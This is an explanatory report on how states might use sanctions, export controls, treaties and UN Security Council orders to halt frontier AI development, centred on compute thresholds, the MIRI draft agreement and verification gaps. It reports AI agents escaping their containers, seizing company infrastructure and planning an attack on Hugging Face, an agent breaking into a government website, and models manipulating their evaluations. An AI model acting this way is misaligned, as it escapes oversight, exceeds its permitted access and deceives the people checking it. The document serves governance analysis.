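# Global sanctions interlocks on frontier AI: how they would work and what law they could rest on

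## What a sanctions interlock would be

A sanctions interlock on frontier AI is an arrangement under which states would use sanctions or trade controls to block frontier AI work until set conditions are met. The term comes from engineering, where an interlock keeps a machine from running until certain conditions are met. For example, a car with a breath-alcohol lock will not start until the driver gives a breath sample under the limit. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models covered would change as the technology advances.

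"Sanctions interlock" is a descriptive phrase with no settled legal meaning, and as of December 2026 no state or group of states operates one. Its possible parts include the powers of the UN Security Council, export controls and financial sanctions, which exist in law, and draft treaties and designs for locks in computer chips, which exist only on paper. Whether governments could combine these into a system that works in both California and Beijing is an open question.

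A factory interlock usually starts from "off", and the operator has to satisfy it before anything moves. An AI interlock could work the same way, or it could start from "on", letting developers continue until a sign of danger stops them and then keeping them stopped until they meet a second condition. The choice determines who has to prove what. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals published since 2023, found researchers on both sides. Righetti looks for tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". If the evidence is unclear, development would continue under Righetti's approach but not under Miotti and Wasil's.

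### What there is to stop

Training creates a model. Chips in a data centre process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model each time someone asks it a question. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

Training and inference mostly use the same hardware today, but they could use different chips. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing that chipmakers stop producing chips capable of training frontier models, perhaps for ten years, and make only inference chips. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the paper, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips would restrict certain operations that training depends on. People would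 keep using existing models while work on stronger ones stopped.

Halting development and halting deployment are therefore different measures. Deployment means putting a model into use, usually by selling access to it, and a government can halt it by ordering the company to switch off that access. The model stays on the company's machines, where engineers can keep training it or use it to develop its successor. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likewise says that limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, slow the growth of capabilities, but a longer wait before release does not.

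The incident behind much of the present debate happened inside OpenAI in July 2026, though Trager (2026) dates it to the spring. According to his *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, about 1,200 of the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their digital containers, took over part of its infrastructure and used it to plan an attack on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. An order against selling the model to the public would have left the agents running. A development halt has the opposite gap, since it leaves every existing model in service, including any whose weights are already on the internet.

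Who gains from a halt depends partly on what the government halts. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers trail American ones by six to seven months, and would trail by thirteen or fourteen if they could not follow American releases so closely. On those figures, delaying American model releases would slow Chinese developers too, while cutting American computing power would shrink the American lead. These are one analyst's estimates of something hard to measure, and the direction of the effect is probably more reliable than the number of months.

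### The six parts

A working interlock would need a rule, evidence, a decision, a legal order, physical enforcement and a release.

The rule sets what work the arrangement blocks and at what point. Most published proposals limit the computation used in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Scholefield and colleagues list proposed thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses the top figure to identify models with "systemic risk". Authorities can measure computation fairly easily, but it is a rough proxy for danger because the link between computation and capability is an empirical regularity, and because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation.

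So somebody has to produce evidence about the model itself, and the science of producing it is weak. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Rewording a test prompt can significantly change a model's results.

Next, a body with the authority to decide finds that the condition holds. Scholefield and colleagues would give that authority, including the power to pause development, to an international network of such institutes. The finding stops nobody until a legal order turns it into a duty on particular people or companies, for instance by refusing an export licence, freezing assets or forbidding a training run.

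Physical enforcement makes the order hard to disobey, and in AI that mostly means control over chips and data centres. Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, set out the case for it in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Data centres are visible from satellites. He thinks this advantage could disappear within a few years as algorithms improve and hardware shrinks.

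The release is the condition that ends the halt, together with somebody's authority to declare that condition met. It is the easiest part to neglect. One proposal in the 2025 review, by Cass-Beggs and others, would forbid the riskiest development "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available", but somebody would have to turn those words into a test. Existing measures tend to lack even a loosely worded condition like this. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that the June 2026 export-control order that made Anthropic suspend its newest models ended within weeks through informal negotiations. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed new limits on China's access to advanced chips, as reported in The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,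 Bessent says*. He spoke of preserving the American lead and named no safety condition that would end the limits. A restriction like that is an ordinary trade control, and it becomes an interlock only when the restricted party can do something definite to have it lifted.

### Sanctions, export controls and treaties

Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that governments impose on a state, company or person to change or punish its conduct. They legally bind mainly the people who might deal with the target. When a government freezes a foreign developer's assets, the banks, suppliers and customers under that government's jurisdiction have to obey, but the developer may break no law of its own country by carrying on. Secondary sanctions threaten third-country firms with penalties for dealing with the target. By cutting off money and commerce, these measures can make a training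 run very expensive, but a developer that already owns its chips and buys its electricity at home could keep going for some time.

An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. It binds the exporter and applies before the item crosses the border, which is why it suits chips. US law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", so the control can apply inside a company's own offices. Export controls have much less effect on chips that a buyer has already received.

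A treaty binds the states that join it and reaches companies through the laws those states pass. It can oblige a government to restrain its own developers, which sanctions and export controls alone do not. If a party violates the treaty, the others can withdraw benefits or apply whatever penalties the text provides. A state that has not joined (a non-party) generally has no obligations under the treaty.

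Sanctions and export controls are an awkward fit for this problem because they mostly apply to foreigners and cross-border transfers, while the developers with the strongest models are American and already have much of their computing power in the United States. The US government would need domestic authority to halt an American laboratory, and any other government would need leverage over Washington.

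### Three designs

The least demanding design is a club of states that denies inputs to outsiders. Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a standards body that a summit declaration could create in months, without a treaty or international inspectors. The body would certify countries whose laws meet its safety standards. Members could then refuse to supply chips, cloud computing and the most capable models to countries that fall short. For example, the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, South Korea memory, and Germany advanced optics. Each member would act under its own export law, so the club would need little new international law. But denial works only on countries that need the inputs, which makes it weaker against the United States, where most of the chips are designed. Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join, especially if their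 trading partners do. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he also sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between them on the pace of AI.

In a mutual halt, the members bind themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested an understanding with China modelled on the SALT agreements, which limited US and Soviet nuclear missiles. Il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia* reports that it would put a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their own successors. This is less than a halt, but the two countries would still be binding themselves. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust between the two governments. Each side would still need evidence that the other had stopped. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian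 research group, has drafted a full agreement of this kind. Miotti's version in Persuasion also borrows from the club. Members would prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, at home and apply export controls or sanctions to any outsider that tries to build it.

A universal order would come from the Security Council under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council require all member states to impose sanctions, even those that would not sign a treaty to do so. But the United States and China can each veto such an order, so the Council could not act against either country's developers if that country's government objected.

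### Why the idea has come up now

Calls to slow AI down predate 2026, but the Hugging Face attack gave them a new audience. Days before the attack, Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported on a plan by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, to delay superintelligence to 2040. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that after the attack, over 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter on "pacing the frontier", Amodei called for slower gains in capability, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. The letter, quoted in Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, asked Washington to "support an international effort" to develop the tools for such pacing. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, called for an outright ban, and by November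 members of Congress were asking for one too. The opponents include the heads of Nvidia and Meta and, above all, President Trump. He told the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Opponents most often cite China. Bessent, for example, calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Others fear losing AI's benefits. The Townhall article proposes that developers use at least 75 per cent of their computing power to serve users, and puts curing cancer ahead of any slowdown.

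### The position in December 2026

Governments have discussed frontier AI at length but made very few binding commitments. The White House accord that followed Amodei's essay put outside evaluators into the laboratories, but it is a voluntary code. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that at a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Altman asked for common standards and rapid incident reporting, and Amodei asked for ways for states to verify what frontier systems can do. The United States rejected international controls at that meeting and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

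Two months later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. There UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to build a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules (Mediafax, *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*). On 24 November Guterres asked the Security Council for "common baselines for frontier AI systems" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026), but no order followed.

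Washington and Beijing have a dialogue on AI, which Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and an unwritten understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor that understanding. The understanding also does not restrict the training of models.

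The vote most relevant to an interlock suggests that many states would oppose one. In November a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly was due to take it up in December. Such resolutions do not bind states. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) describes the resolution as calling for wider access to AI for developing countries and warning against a monopoly of a few companies and states. Many of the 79 states that voted for it would probably see a club that withholds chips as such a monopoly.

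## The trigger, the decision and the release

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed draft of a mutual halt so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that negotiators would have to revise. The draft runs from a measurable limit to the use of force, so readers can check whether each step would lead to the next.

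### The MIRI draft, step by step

Under Article IV, the member states would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much.

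The ban starts at less training compute than leading developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low to leave a margin for error, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

A developer planning a run in the middle band would give its code, data and compute estimate to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. The inspectorate could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt safe uses, such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the ban threshold.

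A limit on chips backs up the limit on training. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and states would by default refuse to allow chip sales to non-parties. Other treaties have used this kind of trade ban.

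If one state suspects another of hiding something, it can ask for a challenge inspection. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, has to approve the request by consensus. The host country must then admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and officials can search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

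Under Article XI, a state facing a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaint goes to the Executive Council. If it finds a violation, the Council can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues base them on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and describe them as a last resort. Except in emergencies, trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council would come first.

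Article II presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so accusers don't have to prove that a particular model is dangerous. The sanctions step is much less definite. The Council can "call for" sanctions, but the text obliges no state to impose them and sets no condition for lifting them. By contrast, a state that uses military force as a Protective Action has to publish the conditions under which it will stop. The lack of a release condition for sanctions is a serious gap in anything meant to work as an interlock.

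### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40 per cent of that. Sixteen of them would then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about five years.

Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times of 7.3 days and two years. They assume 50 per cent use and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. Under either set of assumptions, the owner of the largest permitted unmonitored cluster could pass the lower threshold within three weeks without anybody noticing. The upper threshold, which matters more, is much harder to reach this way.

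Larger hidden clusters would need less time. Under the paper's faster assumptions, 100 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days, 1,000 in under 12 days, and 10,000 in little more than a day. The paper suggests that investigators could find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but it is unsure about 1,000 and expects real difficulty below 100. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore finish a banned run while the two governments were still exchanging letters under Article XI.

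That is less alarming than it sounds, because a run just over the line would only produce a model similar to existing ones. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, would take the same 1,000 chips more than three years.

But this margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years into the agreement would produce a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. After three years the figure would be 2.7 × 10²⁵.

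To keep capability constant, the inspectorate would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, from 10²⁴ to 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen chips could then do in 18 days what had once taken them five years. A cheat could also benefit from waiting. If they waited eighteen months for better methods and then trained on 16 chips for eleven months, they would finish in about two and a half years, half the time they would need if they started at once with the old methods.

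Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of average progress. A yearly review could come too late after a jump like that. Heim and Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, think thresholds may need revising every couple of months. In the MIRI draft, the head of the inspectorate can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

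### Other triggers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a fixed cap before the MIRI draft did. It also set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹ FLOP and a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. Its ban is broader than MIRI's because it covers possession and use as well as development. Read literally, it would take the 50 to 100 existing models above the 10²⁴ threshold out of service. States would report suspected violations to the Security Council and negotiate an enforcement agency later.

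A cap can lead to two kinds of false alarm. It may block a large model that would have been harmless, and the world then loses the model's benefits. Exemptions like MIRI's reduce this loss. A government may also accuse another of a secret training run that never took place. At best, the accused country then has to let foreign inspectors into a sensitive site. At worst, under a text like MIRI's Article XII, another state bombs a data centre on mistaken intelligence. The harm from missing a violation depends mostly on the violation's size. A hidden run slightly over the cap would damage trust more than safety, but one at the frontier could produce the kind of system the treaty exists to prevent.

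The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend uses computation only to decide which models to examine. Auditors examine the model and the developer's security and management, and then the safety institutes decide whether to order a pause. A large but harmless model should pass, so this trigger ought to block fewer useful projects than a cap does.

The tests are hard to interpret. Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. His example of a better test is a randomised trial of whether non-experts with access to the model could make one. A false alarm would delay a product and embarrass the institute, and after a few of them governments might stop listening. Missing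 a dangerous model would probably do more harm than it would under a cap, because auditors need at least a partly trained model to test. By the time they get it wrong, the weights exist and somebody can steal them.

Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, would intervene before a model has the dangerous ability. She suggests shared warning signs such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, unusual growth in computing power, and practices that make it harder for people to see what the systems are doing. She thinks Washington and Beijing could agree on these without agreeing on privacy, censorship or military use, since neither gains from a catastrophe.

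Warning signs would probably raise more false alarms than the other triggers. A company may be using more chips simply because it has more customers. A false alarm would do fairly little harm if the pause were short and limited to particular kinds of work, but rivals would suspect each other of calling pauses for commercial reasons. Missed violations are the bigger problem, because most of these signs are visible only from inside a company, and a government that wanted to protect its own developer could keep them quiet. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that compliance is the sensible choice.

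For sanctions, a limit on chips and computation looks like the best trigger of the three. Foreign inspectors can check it, and it applies before a dangerous model exists. Tests and warning signs seem more useful for deciding when to move the limit. The MIRI draft already provides for some of this. Under Article XIII, the inspectorate would test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits were still low enough.

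### What could count as evidence

Finding a large undeclared data centre is the easiest part of verification. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect its substations, power lines and heat. Sales records show who bought the chips, although Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. To find smaller sites, investigators would depend on technicians, suppliers and whistleblowers, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

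Under the paper's timetable, authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 1,000 by the tenth, but clusters close to the 16-chip limit would take until the second year. Article V gives states only 120 days to register everything above the limit, so many states would miss the deadline without intending to cheat. A sanctions trigger tied to that deadline would punish states for slow administration as well as for concealment.

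At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are but need to find out what the chips are doing. Groups of chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights during training, but they barely need to communicate when they only run a finished model. Inspectors could restrict the cables between groups, which would make large training runs very inefficient and leave ordinary use mostly unaffected. They could also rerun a sample of the operator's declared work and compare the results. Scher (2025) described these methods as early-stage research in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the draft appeared. He also wondered whether the cable limits would still work if developers got better at training across scattered sites.

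Research is much harder to police than chips. The MIRI draft would prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, because better algorithms would otherwise make the thresholds less effective. In the same talk, Scher called verifying this ban one of the plan's weak points. His later study, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 possible mechanisms, from whistleblower rewards and polygraphs to automated code reviews.

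The main obstacle is how little equipment useful research needs. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, who found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. An earlier version of the MIRI draft set the limit for unmonitored chips at eight, and the published version raised it to 16. Neither limit would have brought the research behind that half under monitoring.

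Small experiments are not enough, though, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, and finding out which ones work at scale takes a bigger cluster. Scher therefore likes the idea of reviewing the code of every monitored training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a method on hidden chips, but the team could not use it at a declared data centre without showing it to inspectors. Code review would not help against a state that also has a large hidden data centre, which he considers the hardest case.

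Inspectors could also monitor the researchers with the skills to advance the frontier, of whom there are perhaps tens of thousands. Governments could interview them, track where they work and station auditors in the organisations that employ them. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. Nobody knows whether progress would slow in proportion to effort, but if it did, and fell to a tenth of its former pace, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by about 10 per cent a year instead of two-thirds, and a fixed threshold would last for decades.

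Watching people also becomes less useful as AI systems take over the research. Once copies of a capable model can do the work, a secret project needs only the chips to run them, not researchers whose visas or employment gaps could reveal it.

Most of this evidence would justify suspicion but fall short of proof. For example, if a country's models suddenly improved more than its permitted computation could explain, inspectors would know that something needed investigating, but not who had done what. The best evidence of a hidden site would often come from spies or intercepted messages. To persuade the Executive Council, the accusing government might have to show that evidence to the accused government, which could expose the source.

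### Who can block the finding

Suppose American intelligence identifies what looks like an undeclared data centre in China, and the United States requests a challenge inspection. The Executive Council has to approve the request by consensus, and its only members are the United States and China. Under Article III a proposal without consensus fails, so China can block the inspection. Even if China agreed, it would have a say in choosing the inspectors. The United States could instead file a complaint under Article XI, but a formal finding of violation also needs consensus. China would face the same problem with a suspicious site in Texas.

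Other countries, such as South Korea or France, could complain about either founder but would have no vote unless the two founders admitted them to the Council. As written, the procedure can produce a finding against anyone except the founders, which are the two countries with the strongest AI developers, and only if both founders agree.

The United States and China could each veto any judgment against it at every stage, so each would have only its own intelligence and whatever pressure it could apply alone against the other. Article XII lets any party take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", and the Council reviews the action afterwards. But that review also needs consensus, so a Council member that had bombed a data centre could block a finding that it should not have done so.

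Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the Council reflects where power lies, and they compensate by giving the United States and China everything the inspectorate learns, unfiltered, for their separate intelligence efforts. They have a point, because neither country would be likely to sign an agreement that let a council outvote it. Compliance between the two would then depend on each side's fear of how the other might respond to a violation, much as it did under the nuclear treaties, and the formal procedure would matter mainly for other countries.

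The veto does work well in one case, when a developer asks to start a monitored training run. If either the American or the Chinese inspector refuses, the run does not begin. A suspected secret site, by contrast, keeps running during a disagreement.

Drafters could reverse that default. An inspection could go ahead unless both Council members objected, or the suspected member could lose its vote on that question. A snapback clause works similarly, restoring sanctions unless a vote keeps them off. The agreement could also treat refusal to open a site as a violation that automatically triggers agreed trade restrictions. This would lead to more sanctions on false suspicion, since a government may refuse entry to a military site that has nothing to do with AI. A strong right of inspection might also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections at any facility at short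 notice, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no state has ever requested one.

### How the halt would end

The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift the restrictions once alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had succeeded for several years and experts agreed that its methods worked. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. The Executive Council would have to agree to the change, so either power could keep the halt in place even if the other thought it safe to lift. Miotti would let his future agency lift the cap given "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy systems above it. Neither draft specifies a test for deciding whether its conditions have been met.

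Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them named an achievement that would end the treaty entirely, and they mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave. He then graded seven possible approaches for an AI agreement. "Accuracy" in his table means how well a condition tracks whether the danger has passed. He thinks signatories would value this most, followed by sovereignty.

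| Basis for release | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, including expert findings | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
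| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed term is easy to check because its end date is known, but that date has no connection with safety. Developers who expected the limits to expire could prepare for a burst of training, and they would know when to lobby to end them.

An expert finding comes closer to the real question but is harder to obtain. Governments and the experts they appoint may care about different risks or differ in how cautious they are. Tests can also make a system look safer than it is. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful material. They often succeeded on individual tasks, but no one completed all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people completed all ten within five days. If governments had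 accepted the first result as meeting a treaty's release condition, they would have lifted the limits too early.

Withdrawal protects a state that no longer believes in the agreement, whether or not the risk has gone down. The usual clause lets a country leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still do not recognise that withdrawal.

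Finke recommends a combination. The limits would last five years while a new organisation worked out what evidence should allow them to be relaxed. The signatories would then have to agree on its proposals. If they could not, they could extend the limits for two more years or let the agreement end. This avoids having to define safety before anyone knows how. But a government that wants the halt to end can get its way by refusing every proposal until time runs out. The MIRI draft instead gives that advantage to a government that wants the halt to continue.

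He would also let a state leave on four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that was once far behind but now has enough chips for a training run at the treaty limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the limits before the data centre is ready, or that country may overtake them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so he thinks the notice period should be no longer than that. This would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

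The figure depends on two assumptions that Finke states: that construction will not get faster, and that the members have no way to foresee or stop a rival's build-up, for example by closely monitoring chips. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Effective export controls would therefore weaken the case for an easy exit.

The MIRI draft sets a withdrawal period of twelve months, and Miotti proposes six. Scher and colleagues want the longer period for the benefit of the states that stay. During that time the departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines, or destroy them under supervision, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. A small country might accept those terms, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its data centres in order to leave. Scher and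 colleagues mention stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let each power disable the other's chips remotely, but left them out of the draft.

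## Orders from the UN Security Council

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can bind all 193 UN members, but it has to go through several steps first.

### From a finding to a duty

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council must first determine that a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists. Article 41 then allows it to order measures short of armed force. The article gives examples, such as cutting economic relations and communications, but the Council has never treated them as a complete list. It has ordered arms embargoes, asset freezes and travel bans, and in 1993 it created a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia. A ban on supplying AI chips would be an ordinary use of Article 41. The Council could arguably ban large training runs too, though that would be unusual.

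Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. This duty falls on governments, so a laboratory in California or Hangzhou would not have to obey an order until its own government turned it into national law. A government that lacked the power under its own law to stop a training run would have to obtain that power.

Article 103 gives a state's obligations under the Charter priority over conflicting obligations under other treaties. In 1992 Libya relied on an aviation treaty to resist handing over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing, but the International Court of Justice held, at a preliminary stage, that the Council's order came first. A country that stopped selling lithography machines on the Council's orders could likewise cite Article 103 against a complaint under a trade agreement. Article 2(7) protects domestic matters from UN intervention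 but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII, so a government could not object that a data centre on its own soil is a domestic matter.

The obstacle is Article 27 of the UN Charter, under which a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. Parties to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII, so the United States could veto an order to halt an American training run. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of each veto to debate it, but it cannot overturn one.

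### Could training a model be a threat to the peace?

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has interpreted the phrase broadly, applying it to terrorism in general, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, in 2014, the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. In the *Tadić* case of 1995, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal described a threat to the peace as more of a political concept than a legal one, though they added that the Council must stay within the purposes of the UN. No court routinely reviews these findings. If nine members voted to call frontier training a threat and no permanent member voted against it, the law would probably not stop them.

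The case for such a finding is that a threat need not be illegal or already under way, and that an AI system that escapes its developer can do harm in other countries. This has already happened on a small scale. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The same day, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council it faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of its members could contain alone.

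However, few governments would defend terrorism or a private nuclear arsenal, whereas training a model is lawful commercial work that most governments want more of. Nobody can reliably tell before a training run whether the resulting model will be dangerous, so the Council would have to judge the run a threat by the amount of computation it uses. The Council's usual practice is also a poor guide. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* points out that the Council was designed to respond to identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and calls the implications of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped".

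The Security Council's vote on climate change is a discouraging precedent. In December 2021, twelve members supported a draft resolution treating climate change as a security risk, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained. The opponents argued that the subject belonged in the UN's climate negotiations. Governments could similarly argue that AI belongs in the General Assembly, which now has its own bodies for it.

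The Council could more easily defend a narrower finding, for example that AI agents outside anyone's control threaten the peace when they attack computers across borders. But an order based on that finding would apply only after somebody had built the agents. To stop a training run in advance, the Council would have to accept the more speculative argument.

### Making rules for every state

Most UN sanctions concern one country or conflict, but an interlock needs a rule that applies to every state. The Council has made two important rules of this kind, both unanimously. The first was resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It has no end date and requires every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, deny terrorists safe haven and freeze their funds.

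Resolution 1540, from April 2004, is the closer model for AI. It requires every state to forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the export of related materials. A Council committee collects reports from governments and matches states that need help with states that offer it, but it cannot punish a state that does little.

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which excludes governments' own weapons programmes. If an AI resolution used the same definition, a laboratory with a government licence would fall outside the ban, and Washington and Beijing could exempt all their developers by licensing them. The resolution would then apply to rogue operators but not to the companies with the strongest models.

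Every state should by now have passed the laws that Resolution 1540 requires, and a group that made a biological weapon would break them whether or not it used a chatbot. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested the Council start with "narrow" agreements that all states could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Such a ban would have a real chance of passing, but to add much to 1540 it would have to put duties on the companies that build the models, such as testing before release whether a model can help make these weapons.

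Many states think the Council should not make general rules. The Charter gave it emergency powers to deal with particular crises, while permanent rules normally come from treaties, which each state can negotiate and refuse to join. India and Pakistan raised this objection in 2004, although Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for Resolution 1540. Supporters replied that nothing in Article 41 limits the Council to one country at a time, and that a treaty would have taken years while terrorists looked for weapons.

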